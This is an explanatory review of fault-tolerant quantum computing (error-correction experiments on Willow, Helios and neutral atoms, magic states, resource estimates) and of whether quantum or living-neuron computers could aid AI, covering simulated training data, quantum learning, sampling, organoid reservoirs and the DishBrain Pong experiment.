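Some logical gates are easy to apply. In the colour code, the machine can apply a logical Hadamard gate by applying a Hadamard gate to each physical qubit in the block. It can apply a logical CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is in state 1, by pairing up the physical qubits of two blocks and applying a CNOT to each pair. An error on one qubit then cannot spread to others in the same block. Both gates belong to the family of Clifford gates. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of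 Clifford gates and standard measurements, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one gate from outside the family. The usual choice is the T gate, which rotates the phase of state 1 by an eighth of a turn.

No error-correcting code allows every necessary gate to be applied qubit by qubit. The machine therefore prepares a separate logical qubit in a magic state, which stores the effect of one T gate, and transfers that effect to the data with a CNOT and a measurement, using up the magic state. Depending on the measurement's result, the data may need another gate, so the decoder has to finish while the calculation is still running.

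Any error in the magic state passes into the data. The standard remedy, distillation, combines many poor magic states into a few good ones. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses fewer resources. It repeatedly checks a magic state in a small code, discards it if a check fails, and otherwise moves it into a surface code. This reduced the error 40-fold and gave a fidelity of 0.9999, with an uncertainty about as large as the remaining error, but only 8% of attempts survived. A calculation with a billion T gates needs magic states with an error rate of about one in a billion, so states cultivated at this level would still need distillation.

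A Toffoli gate takes four to seven T gates, and a rotation by an arbitrary angle takes dozens. This is a problem for the trainable circuits proposed as quantum neural networks, which consist largely of such rotations. A rotation is one of the least demanding operations on today's uncorrected hardware, but it would be among the most demanding on a fault-tolerant machine.

### Four kinds of hardware

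Superconducting circuits are the fastest of the main types of qubit. Their gates take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, and Willow, Google's 105-qubit chip, completes a cycle of error checks in 1.1 microseconds. Manufacturers can print the circuits on chips, but the qubits are fixed in place and interact only with their neighbours, so a gate between distant qubits takes many extra steps. On IBM's 156-qubit Boston processor, about 2 in 1,000 two-qubit gates fail.

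Trapped-ion computers hold single charged atoms in electric fields. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) describes Helios, which stores 98 barium ions in a ring and moves them into two side arms for cooling and gates. Any two ions can meet there, so gates between distant qubits need much less extra work than on a fixed chip. According to Scientific American, Helios's one-qubit gates fail 2.5 times in 100,000 and its two-qubit gates 79 times in 100,000. But moving and cooling ions is slow, and one cycle of error checks takes several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. A larger machine would also have to deliver laser light to many more ions and control their movements.

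Neutral-atom computers hold uncharged atoms in focused laser beams and can move them. They may be the easiest type of quantum computer to scale up, and the company Atom Computing (2026) has developed systems with more than 1,000 qubits. However, atoms heat up and escape from their traps, and error rates are higher. In the company's main error-correction experiment, the results of about one in five error checks changed unexpectedly between cycles, compared with one in twelve on Willow.

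Photonic computers store qubits in photons, particles of light that travel through optical chips and fibres. Photons hold their state well, and existing chip factories can make many of the components. But photons hardly affect one another, so the usual gates between them succeed only some of the time, and many photons are lost. A large machine would have to attempt each operation many times in parallel and correct for the missing photons.

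*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) compared superconducting and trapped-ion machines on the same test. The team, which includes Quantinuum staff, ran random circuits of increasing size and recorded the largest that kept about 61% of its ideal signal. Each one-qubit rotation counted as one operation and each CNOT as two.

| Machine | Largest successful circuit (operations) | Effective operations per second |
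|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20,000,000 |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with the seven-qubit code | 40 | 4.9 |

Helios runs circuits seven times as large as Willow's, but about 66,000 times more slowly. In the last row, Helios computes with up to eight logical qubits and applies T gates made from magic states. Error correction made the result much worse, because the extra operations introduced more errors than such a small code could remove. Proctor and colleagues chose the code for its simplicity, and better codes exist, but no error-corrected machine has yet beaten the best uncorrected machines on this test.

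### Codes that improve with size

Google's Willow chip provided the first clear evidence that larger codes work better. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the surface code's distance increased, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7. The largest code used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. It preserved its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. Google has since lowered the error rate to about 0.077%, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

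The same team looked for rarer faults with a simpler code that protects against only one kind of flip. The error rate fell steeply as the code grew, but the improvement slowed beyond distance 15, and the rate levelled off at about one error in ten billion cycles. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits, and the team did not know why. The threshold formula assumes that errors are mostly independent, and increasing the distance by any practical amount does little against a burst that affects a large part of the code.

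In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported a much steeper improvement on Helios. They stored a logical qubit in colour codes of three sizes and ran 20 cycles of checks on each.

| Distance | Data qubits | With check qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

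The error rate fell by a factor of 14 at the first step and about 8 at the second, and the team's fit to all three points gives a factor of 12 per step. The result at distance 7, five errors per million cycles, is based on only three failures in 580,000 cycles, so the true rate could easily be from three to nine per million. Even nine per million is far below Willow's rate.

Much of the improvement came from correcting leakage, in which an ion moves into one of six energy levels that the computer does not use. Errors then spread through every gate that involves the ion. The team used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the levels the computer uses while the machine was cooling and moving them, so the correction took no extra time. This correction reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

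Computing with the logical qubits produced more errors than storing them. Random two-qubit Clifford gates failed 7 times in 10,000 at distance 3, hardly better than the 9.5 in 10,000 for gates on bare physical qubits. At distance 5 they failed 7 times in 100,000. The gates failed only about twice as often as storage did at the same distance. News reports put the difference at roughly ten times because they compared gates at distance 5 with storage at distance 7. Helios could not run these gates at distance 7, because two such logical qubits need 146 ions, more than it has.

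The experiment did not include T gates, and the decoding took place afterwards. Steven Flammia, a physicist at Virginia Tech who was not involved, called the result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low during more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Neutral atoms passed a similar but easier test in June 2026. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (Atom Computing and collaborators, 2026) compared 32-atom and 64-atom versions of a code similar to the surface code. The larger version reduced errors from 0.74% to 0.56% per cycle, a factor of only 1.3. The more important advance was keeping the machine supplied with atoms. The team swapped the roles of data and check atoms in every cycle so that each atom was regularly measured and cooled, replaced lost atoms from a nearby store, and refilled the store during the run. This allowed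 the code to run for up to 90 cycles. In a separate test with a simpler code, the stored information lasted more than three minutes, although individual atoms lasted only about ten seconds.

### Detecting errors and counting logical qubits

Some announcements report far more logical qubits than these experiments used. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation that used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes. They encoded the 70 logical qubits in only 97 physical ones.

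So few physical qubits were enough because the code detected errors without correcting them, and the team discarded any run in which a check failed. The T gates were also much easier to apply than those of a fault-tolerant machine, and they required no magic states. On IBM's hardware, the control software can apply a T gate to a physical qubit by adjusting the phase of later pulses, which adds almost no noise. The team placed these gates only where they would not disturb the checks.

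The calculation sampled from a random circuit, a task that has no practical use but was supposed to be infeasible for ordinary computers. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) soon calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37 minutes on 256 NVIDIA H100 chips. The qubits formed an open line, and simulating the circuit from one end of the line to the other took far less memory than simulating it forwards in time. The probabilities agreed with IBM's estimate of the circuit's fidelity, which confirmed that the quantum computer had worked, but the simulation also removed its claimed advantage over ordinary computers.

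The IBM team then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which defeats this method. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the revised experiment, which used 64 logical qubits, 314 T gates and 76 physical qubits. Error detection made the fidelity 131 times higher, but only about 4 runs in 10,000 passed every check. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot scale indefinitely. If a circuit ten times as long had ten times as many chances to fail, it would pass every check about once in 10³⁴ runs.

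Quantinuum has reported even more logical qubits on Helios, a machine of almost the same size. Its paper *Skinny Logic* describes 94 of them linked in a single entangled state with a fidelity of 94.9%, but these too had only error detection.

QuEra, another neutral-atom company, has proposed error-correcting codes that need only about two physical qubits per logical qubit. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) lists this ratio among the advances of 2026, but it comes from simulations and applies only to memory. According to the review, protecting a calculation still requires substantial work. Codes like these pack many logical qubits into one large block, which makes it harder to operate on one logical qubit without affecting the others.

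Quantinuum has tested a less extreme version on hardware. Its Helix code, announced in September 2026, stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits and had a memory error rate of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per logical qubit, according to Quantum Computing Report. That rate is close to the colour code's at distance 5, but Helix uses about half as many data qubits per logical qubit.

### Extrapolating from Helios

If errors kept falling twelvefold at each step, six more steps beyond distance 7 would cut the error rate by a factor of 12⁶, or about three million, from 5 in a million to about 2 in a trillion at distance 19. A colour code of distance d has (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits, so each logical qubit would need 271, and 100 logical qubits would need about 27,000. Live Science reports that Quantinuum estimates about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, compared with 900,000 for a superconducting machine.

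The second figure is plausible. If the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 per step from Willow's 2024 result, it would take 27 steps to reach 2 in a trillion. The code distance would then be 61, which requires 7,441 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 744,000 for 100 logical qubits. Google's more recent improvement would lower the total.

The figure of 27,000 leaves out check qubits. Helios used almost as many check qubits as data qubits, and at that ratio 100 logical qubits would need about 54,000 ions. Sharing check qubits between blocks would reduce the number but make each cycle slower. Both figures cover only storage, and a working computer would need more ions to prepare magic states.

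Uncertainty about the factor of 12 matters little. If errors fell only eightfold at each step, as they did between distances 5 and 7, the error rate at distance 19 would be about 2 in 100 billion. One more step, to distance 21 and 331 data qubits, would bring it back down to about 2 in a trillion.

A larger risk is that the pattern will not hold in machines with more ions. The extrapolation assumes that a machine with tens of thousands of ions will have gates as good as those of a 98-ion machine, and that no rare fault will affect many ions at once. Helios has not run long enough to show whether it has a limit like that of Google's chip, which is one error in ten billion cycles. At several milliseconds per cycle, that many cycles would take Helios more than a year.

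### What AI algorithms would need

For AI algorithms, the number of gates is a much greater obstacle than the number of logical qubits. A hundred logical qubits may be enough for some of them. The weights of the large LLaMA model fit into 36, and Liu and colleagues' linear-system method of training would need about 90 for a model of that size, not counting working space. For comparison, the table includes two well-studied problems from outside AI: breaking an encryption key and calculating the energy of FeMoco, the metal cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia.

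| Calculation | Logical qubits | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Matching eight short DNA sequences with quantum oracle sketching | 9 | 4 × 10⁵ two-qubit gates |
| Breaking an RSA-2048 key | 1,399 | 7 × 10⁸ Toffoli gates |
| Energy of FeMoco | 1,459 | 10⁹ Toffoli gates |
| Loading LLaMA's weights once | 36 | 6 × 10¹⁰ two-qubit gates and over 10¹² T gates |

The first of these could become possible fairly soon. The DNA circuit would have about 28 errors per run with Helios's distance-5 logical gates. If gate errors kept falling ninefold with each increase of two in distance, as they did from distance 3 to 5, the circuit would have about one error in three runs at distance 9. Nine logical qubits at that distance need about 1,100 ions, plus more for magic states. But the task is so small that an ordinary computer does it almost instantly.

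Proctor and colleagues estimate that the RSA and FeMoco calculations would require circuits of 250 to 340 million operations in their benchmark's units, about 200,000 times as many as Helios can run now. They also modelled future error-corrected machines with up to 10,000 freely connected physical qubits and two-qubit gates that fail once in 10,000 uses. These machines reached 2.2 million operations, less than a hundredth of the number required.

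Loading LLaMA's weights takes about a thousand times as many non-Clifford gates as either problem. QRAM would avoid most of those gates but would need trillions of physical qubits. Algorithms that do ordinary arithmetic on a quantum computer need fewer qubits, but still far more than 100 logical ones. The hypothetical machine that Hoefler and colleagues compared with an A100 chip had 10,000 logical qubits. At distance 19, these would require about 5.4 million ions, including check qubits.

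## What quantum computers could supply to AI besides faster training

Quantum computers are far better suited to chemistry than to training language models, so they might help AI most by producing data that ordinary computers cannot, while silicon chips still do the training. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) make the broadest case for this in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*. They compare a quantum computer to a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory that can run otherwise infeasible experiments. Both have a stake in the technology, since Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company.

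### The short list of large speedups

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than classical ones, and they consider many of them useful for AI. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), from Neven's laboratory, are more cautious. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, they looked for families of problems where quantum computers achieve a greater than quadratic speedup on typical cases that someone can generate. They list 15, most from number theory and cryptography, and conclude that outside code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems, nobody has convincingly matched such a speedup to a valuable practical problem.

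More than 4,000 papers cite HHL, the quantum algorithm for linear equations, but Babbush and colleagues know of none that identifies a promising real use in which the speedup remains greater than quadratic. A few of the 15 problems resemble machine learning, including tensor principal component analysis, which looks for a hidden pattern in a noisy table with three or more dimensions. For 100 variables, it would take about 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates, or more than 300 years at 10 microseconds per gate. The team lists its practical application as "unknown".

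Simulation is therefore the main hope for AI, and its most direct use is to generate training data.

### Training data from simulated molecules

Electrons in a molecule repel one another, so an exact description has to cover all of them together, and its size grows exponentially with their number. Chemists usually rely on density functional theory (DFT), an approximation that takes much less computation but can be badly wrong when the electrons' positions depend strongly on one another. Simulating how atoms move can take millions or billions of separate energy calculations. A neural network called an interatomic potential can quickly predict these energies from the atoms' positions, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its training data.

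Do, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, followed this route from quantum computer to finished simulation. One of their three problems was how strongly water binds to HKUST-1, a porous crystal that contains copper:

1. The team chose 14 positions of a water molecule near a copper atom.
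2. For each position, a superconducting quantum computer sampled the possible arrangements of two electrons in two orbitals (the states that electrons can occupy), using 10,000 measurements. An ordinary computer then calculated the energy, adding the effects of the other electrons and treating the surrounding crystal with DFT.
3. The team used the 14 energies, together with 12 from the other two problems, to fine-tune a network already trained on DFT data. They mixed in 0.1% of the original data so that the network would not lose what it had learned.
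4. The fine-tuned network calculated the energy of about 2.1 million random placements of the water molecule, and the team averaged the results.

Before fine-tuning, the network predicted a binding energy of 28.8 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol) at the copper sites. Afterwards it predicted 47.3, close to the reference value of 48.0. Fine-tuning worked less well on the second problem, in which the team trained the network on three energies for a reaction in open space and tested it on the same reaction inside a carbon nanotube. The error in the energy barrier fell from 64 to 20 kJ/mol, but the error in the energy of the product rose from 31 to 51. A few accurate data points seem able to correct a network, but mainly in conditions like those the data cover.

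The study did not need a quantum computer, because a laptop can do the same calculations exactly. Two electrons of opposite spin in two orbitals have only four possible arrangements, and the largest calculation in the study involved 36. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from very few energies, but it does not show that those energies have to come from a quantum computer.

For a molecule that does strain ordinary computers, each data point would take much longer. Babbush and colleagues cite an estimate that computing one energy of FeMoco, the ammonia-making metal cluster, would take nine hours on five million physical qubits. At that rate, 26 energies would take ten days and a thousand about a year. A full simulation requires millions, which would take over a thousand years, so even with a good quantum computer, researchers would need a neural network to make the results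 useful.

Spiropulu and Neven also propose using quantum computers to find the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts these shapes, learned from a database that took fifty years to assemble, and data remain scarce for proteins attached to other molecules or to cell membranes. Magnetic resonance picks up signals from atomic nuclei, which influence one another by amounts that depend on how far apart they are. A quantum computer could simulate the signals a proposed shape would give, and researchers could adjust the shape until the simulation matched the measurement. Google and the University of California, Berkeley have tried this on small organic molecules. According to Babbush and colleagues, simulating 32 nuclei would take 100 logical qubits and 3 × 10⁷ Toffoli gates per run, about a thirtieth of the number needed for FeMoco, but a protein has thousands of nuclei.

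Another of Spiropulu and Neven's examples is much further off. In a fusion reactor, fast particles slow down as they pass through hot, dense fuel, a process that is very hard to measure in experiments. Spiropulu and Neven say that simulating it is feasible for a quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues list an estimate of 6,200 logical qubits and 10¹⁵ Toffoli gates for the simulation, which would again take one machine centuries if it applied the gates one at a time.

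### Getting the same data from ordinary computers

The main objection is that classical simulation may supply equally good data. FeMoco was for years the standard example of a molecule that required a quantum computer, and in December 2025 Babbush and colleagues wrote that no classical method had solved it accurately enough. A month later, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated the energy of the FeMoco model used in most estimates of the quantum computing resources needed.

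FeMoco has many unpaired electrons, each of which acts as a small magnet. The magnets can point in different directions and the electrons can sit on different atoms, which gave Zhai and colleagues 78,750 starting configurations. They found that each low-energy state consists largely of one configuration, rather than the intricate mixture many researchers had expected, so the difficulty lay in finding the right one. They ranked the candidates with a fast method, discarded most, and ranked the rest with slower, more accurate methods. They then applied two quite different methods to the best candidates and extrapolated the results of each to its exact limit. The two answers differed by less than 3 kJ/mol, which is within the error of about 4 kJ/mol that chemists call chemical accuracy.

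No theory guarantees the extrapolations, and the best energy that one of the methods reached directly was still 37 kJ/mol above the final estimate. Closing that gap without extrapolation would take the whole of Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers, about 23 hours at perfect efficiency. The latest estimate for a quantum computer is 8.6 hours. A quantum computer would therefore still be useful for checking the result, but it no longer seems to be the only source of such data. Zhai and colleagues suggest combining accurate classical data with machine learning to study how the real enzyme works.

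AI strengthens the objection. Researchers have used neural networks to represent quantum states since 2017, and The Quantum Insider, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reported that this progress might reduce demand for quantum computers in chemistry and materials science. But AI also improves quantum algorithms. Researchers from Harvard, the quantum computing company QuEra and Anthropic used the AI model Claude to look for ways to run eight of them with fewer resources. In one simulation of molecules, Claude cut the number of qubits from 252 to 142 and the number of gates from 6,000 to just over 1,000, according to the Italian news report *L'IA aiuta a semplificare i complessi algoritmi dei computer quantistici* in Alto Adige.

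The case for quantum computers is stronger in dynamics, the way a quantum system changes over time. Spiropulu and Neven argue that classical methods may be able to handle a molecule's lowest-energy state but not dynamics. Results so far are mixed. Babbush and colleagues report that IBM and D-Wave each claimed in 2024 to have calculated a measurable quantity that ordinary computers could not, and that other groups soon challenged both claims. Classical simulations also matched a 2025 result from Quantinuum. A 2025 result from Google, on how disturbances spread through a quantum circuit, still stood when their paper appeared.

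Even where quantum computers outperform classical ones, AI might need them only for a while. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) points out that physical quantities tend to vary smoothly as a system's properties change, so a model trained on enough examples can predict the rest. Babbush and colleagues contrast this with problems such as factoring, where learning from solved cases gives a model almost no help with the next one. Factoring will therefore always need a quantum computer, and its results make poor training data. Quantum data are useful for training when a model can generalise from them, but the better it generalises, the fewer quantum calculations are needed.

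### Learning from quantum experiments

The second proposal addresses a shortage of measurements rather than computing power, so faster classical simulation could not replace it. Scientists normally measure each copy of a quantum system separately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) showed that storing copies in a quantum memory and measuring them together can reveal the same facts from exponentially fewer copies.

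In their main test, a scientist receives copies of a state of n qubits and can measure any one of three properties of each qubit, called X, Y and Z, getting +1 or −1. The state hides a list of which property to measure on which qubits. Multiplying the results for the right list gives the same sign in 97.5% of copies, but measuring the wrong property on even one listed qubit makes the product random. Measuring one property of a qubit destroys the information about the other two, and the scientist learns which two lists to choose between only after finishing all the measurements. The team proved that the number of copies needed when measuring them one at a time grows as 2ⁿ, reaching roughly a million for 20 qubits.

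Measuring two copies together avoids the need to choose between X, Y and Z. For each qubit and its partner in the other copy, a joint measurement gives the products of their two X values, two Y values and two Z values at once, but not the individual values. Multiplying the matching products for every qubit on the correct list gives +1 about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a wrong list. With perfect equipment, a dozen or so pairs of copies are enough to tell the correct list from a wrong one, however many qubits there are.

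The team ran the test on Google's Sycamore processor with states of up to 20 qubits, using up to 40 qubits to hold two copies. They interpreted the results with a neural network trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits. Despite the noise, this method needed far fewer copies than the proven minimum for any method that measures them separately. *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (2025) reports an improvement of more than 11 orders of magnitude over a standard classical approach in an experiment with light, including a provable advantage of 9.2 orders. *Exponential separations between learning with and without quantum memory* (2021), a theoretical paper, concludes that fewer than 100 qubits could already help experimenters.

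But Sycamore prepared the states it then measured. Learning about nature this way would require a sensor that passes a quantum state to the computer without measuring it, and Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that this technology does not yet exist. They suggest dark matter searches and particle colliders as possible uses. Text, images and ordinary scientific records are already classical data, so this method cannot help a model learn from them. It could give AI systems new facts about physics, but it would not make them cheaper to train.

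### Sampling

Generative AI works by sampling. A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, and measuring a quantum state also draws a sample from a distribution, sometimes one that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Google has demonstrated this with random circuits since 2019, but Babbush and colleagues argue that such samples cannot be useful. To be useful, they would have to perform noticeably better than easily generated fakes, since otherwise people would use the fakes. That difference in performance would be a way to check the samples, and no efficient check is known for random circuits.

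*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) came closer to machine learning with a quantum model that learns its distribution from data. The model takes a string of bits and produces another, and the more zeros the input contains, the harder the output is for an ordinary computer to sample. An ordinary computer can learn the model's parameters efficiently from training examples whose inputs vary in difficulty. The design also avoids barren plateaus, the flat regions that stall the training of many quantum circuits. The model needs a quantum computer only to produce new outputs, which the team did with 68 qubits.

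But the team built the distribution to have these properties, and nobody has shown that language or images share them. Spiropulu and Neven themselves note that a practical advantage in generating images or video is not yet established. Language models would gain little from such an advantage when choosing words, because picking a token takes almost no computation once the model has calculated the probabilities.

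Multiverse Computing already sells a model trained partly on quantum samples. *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, which the company published in September 2026, describes shrinking an open language model and then retraining it to restore its abilities. Part of the retraining text came from a second language model in which quantum circuits replaced a sixth of the layers. Some of the circuits ran on an IBM quantum processor and others on a simulation of its noise. The retrained model scored 4% to 6% higher on several tests, but the company had also broadened the rest of the training data and did not report results without the quantum part. In the similar experiment by Amoussou and colleagues, an ordinary network of the same size did better than the quantum circuits, so there is little reason to credit the circuits for the higher scores.

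### Materials for chips and batteries

Quantum simulation might also add computing power indirectly, by helping engineers find better materials for chips or for the batteries that help power data centres. Babbush and colleagues think solids offer more industrial uses than single molecules, partly because solids are more often hard to simulate on ordinary computers. They are also hard to simulate on quantum computers. For lithium nickel oxide, a battery material, one method would need 90 million physical qubits and nine months to calculate a single energy. Calculating fourteen energies, as many as Do and colleagues used for water in HKUST-1, would take over ten years. Another method needs only 1,400 logical qubits but 10¹⁴ Toffoli gates, which would take about 30 years per energy at 10 microseconds a gate.

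Babbush and colleagues list the computing resources needed for simulation problems including batteries, catalysts, solar cells and fusion fuel, but no materials for computer chips. They also warn that faster simulation changes little when the slow step is a different one, as in drug development, where most of the time and money goes into testing drugs in people. A new chip material would likewise have to work in factory production before it added any compute.

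For now, AI is helping to develop quantum computers rather than the reverse. NVision used AI to simulate hundreds of molecules, made about 40 of them, and found one that can form a thin layer on an ordinary chip and turn it into a quantum chip, according to Reuters' *German startup NVision shows new path to quantum computing chips* (October 2026).

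## Computing with living neurons

Developers of neuron-based computers hope that living nerve cells can learn tasks directly, from less data than artificial networks need. These computers would not do AI's arithmetic, whereas quantum computers would do it in a different way. So far, neurons in dishes have helped to recognise speakers and Braille letters, moved the paddle in the video game Pong, and steered a simulated agent towards food. The cells may have learned in some of these experiments, but in others ordinary software did all the learning.

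### From stem cells to spikes

Human neurons for these devices usually start as skin or blood cells from a donor. Technicians reprogram them into stem cells, which can become many other types of cell, and then turn the stem cells into neurons. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the process for the CL1, a biological computer made by the Australian company Cortical Labs. They placed 100,000 to 200,000 neurons on a chip with 60 electrodes and let them mature for 60 days. In that time, neurons grow connections called synapses and begin to fire brief electrical pulses called spikes.

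An ordinary computer can encode data as pulses in different ways. In place coding, the choice of electrode carries the information. In rate coding, the number of pulses per second does. To encode a value x that lies between x_min and x_max, the computer uses the frequency

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Suppose a sensor reads −1 when food is to the left, 0 when it is straight ahead and 1 when it is to the right. If the frequencies range from 4 to 40 pulses per second, the cells receive 4, 22 or 40 pulses per second, respectively.

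To read the cells' response, software detects spikes as signals well above the background noise, and a decoder converts them into an output. A simple decoder divides the chip into regions, assigns an action to each, and selects the action for the most active region.

Recording electrodes can pick up stimulation pulses that look like spikes, so the computer may read its own signal instead of neural activity. In pilot tests for *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) found that their first filter against this was unreliable. They replaced it with a stricter one that ignored the output regions whenever the system sent a pulse.

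### Reservoir computing and closed-loop learning

In reservoir computing, only a simple program is trained, usually one that adds up weighted signals. Alone, such a program can't, for example, detect when exactly one of two on-off signals is on. But if some neurons fire only when both are on, the program can add the two signals and subtract twice the activity of those neurons. The result is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise. A large network of neurons produces many such combinations without training. Its activity also takes time to fade, so its response reflects recent inputs as well as the current one.

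According to *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*, any physical system with a rich enough nonlinear response and a fading memory could in theory serve as a reservoir. So a good result does not show that living cells were necessary. A fair test would compare the cells with an artificial reservoir and with the same program reading the original data directly.

Closed-loop learning aims to train the tissue itself. The neurons' spikes control something, such as a paddle in a game, and the result determines what stimulation the neurons receive next. If the encoder and decoder stay fixed, any lasting improvement in performance has to come from the cells.

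### Why backpropagation does not work on living cells

Artificial networks learn mainly through backpropagation, the backward pass through the layers that finds a correction for each weight. For the weight from neuron i to neuron j, the correction is proportional to

aᵢ × δⱼ, where δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, and δⱼ measures how much the input to neuron j contributed to the final error. To find δⱼ, the computer needs the slope f′(zⱼ) of neuron j's response and the weight wⱼₖ of every connection from j to the next layer.

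The electrodes under a dish of neurons detect spikes but do not measure the strength of synapses, and there are far fewer electrodes than cells. The system Kagan and colleagues used recorded from 1,024 electrodes under roughly a million cells. Even if a computer connected to the neurons could calculate the right correction for a particular synapse, it would have no way to apply it. For the same reason, nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another the way AI companies copy trained weights.

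Experimenters can only stimulate the tissue and rely on the cells' own rules for changing synapses. Scientists do not fully understand those rules. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues consider it unlikely that brains use backpropagation and list several competing theories. Kagan and colleagues based their feedback on one of them, the free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If that is right, random stimulation after a mistake should push neurons away from the activity that caused it. A more conventional explanation is that regular, rapid pulses strengthen existing connections while random ones disrupt them. On either account, the feedback goes to many cells at once and does not specify which synapses should become stronger or weaker.

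### Recognising sounds and Braille

Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues presented in 2023, is the best-known neuron-based reservoir. The team placed one brain organoid on an array of thousands of electrodes, converted 240 recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels into pulses, and trained a program to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports an accuracy of 78%, plus or minus about 5 points, with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Guessing would be right about one time in eight. Brainoware could also predict a chaotic mathematical sequence, with a score of 0.82 out of 1, but Neuroscience News' *Innovative Brain Cell Chips Unlock New Horizons in Speech Recognition* notes that it trailed conventional systems.

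It is less clear how much the organoid itself learned. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training and that the organoid's connections changed. But according to Guo, the part the team trained was the output layer, which is ordinary software. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that in reservoir experiments, better classification usually comes from a better classifier, whether or not the tissue has also changed.

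In October 2026, researchers at the University of Bristol reported a study of Braille recognition using brain organoids that were not meant to learn. According to New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, a touch sensor scanned Braille letters, a fixed code turned the readings into pulses, and a conventional program classified the responses of organoids with about 10,000 cells each. The program identified 61% of letters from one organoid's responses and 83% from the responses of three.

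Much of that gain could come from averaging out noise. If three organoids are each right 61% of the time, make independent errors and never agree on the same wrong letter, a simple vote is right about 75% of the time. A program that weighs all three responses together can do better. The sensor's readings already contained the information needed to tell the letters apart, so the natural comparison is a classifier that uses the readings directly, but New Atlas does not mention one.

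A flat electrode array touches only the surface of an organoid. In 2026, a Princeton University team that included Tian-Ming Fu addressed this problem with a soft three-dimensional mesh of microscopic wires and electrodes. Tens of thousands of neurons grew around the mesh, so the researchers could stimulate and record them from inside the network. They studied the network for more than six months and trained an algorithm to distinguish pulse patterns that differed in position or timing. Because software again did the classifying, the main advance is better access to the cells.

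### DishBrain and Pong

Closed-loop experiments go back to the early 2000s. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Steve Potter's group connected cultured neurons to a simulated animal, and Thomas DeMarse and colleagues later used such neurons to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023) argues that early attempts at goal-directed learning were not robust or detailed enough to support firm conclusions.

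Kagan and colleagues' system, DishBrain, attracted far more attention. The team grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip and connected them to a simplified version of Pong:

1. One of eight electrodes indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle. The pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached.
2. Software counted spikes in two sets of regions. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
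3. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses, then a pause, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

In 239 of the main experiment's 399 sessions, neurons received the normal game signals. The rest were controls, in which the chip held only nutrient fluid, the neurons received no information about the game, or random noise moved the paddle. The team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15. Only the neurons that received the game signals hit the ball significantly more often in the later period, when they also did better than every control group.

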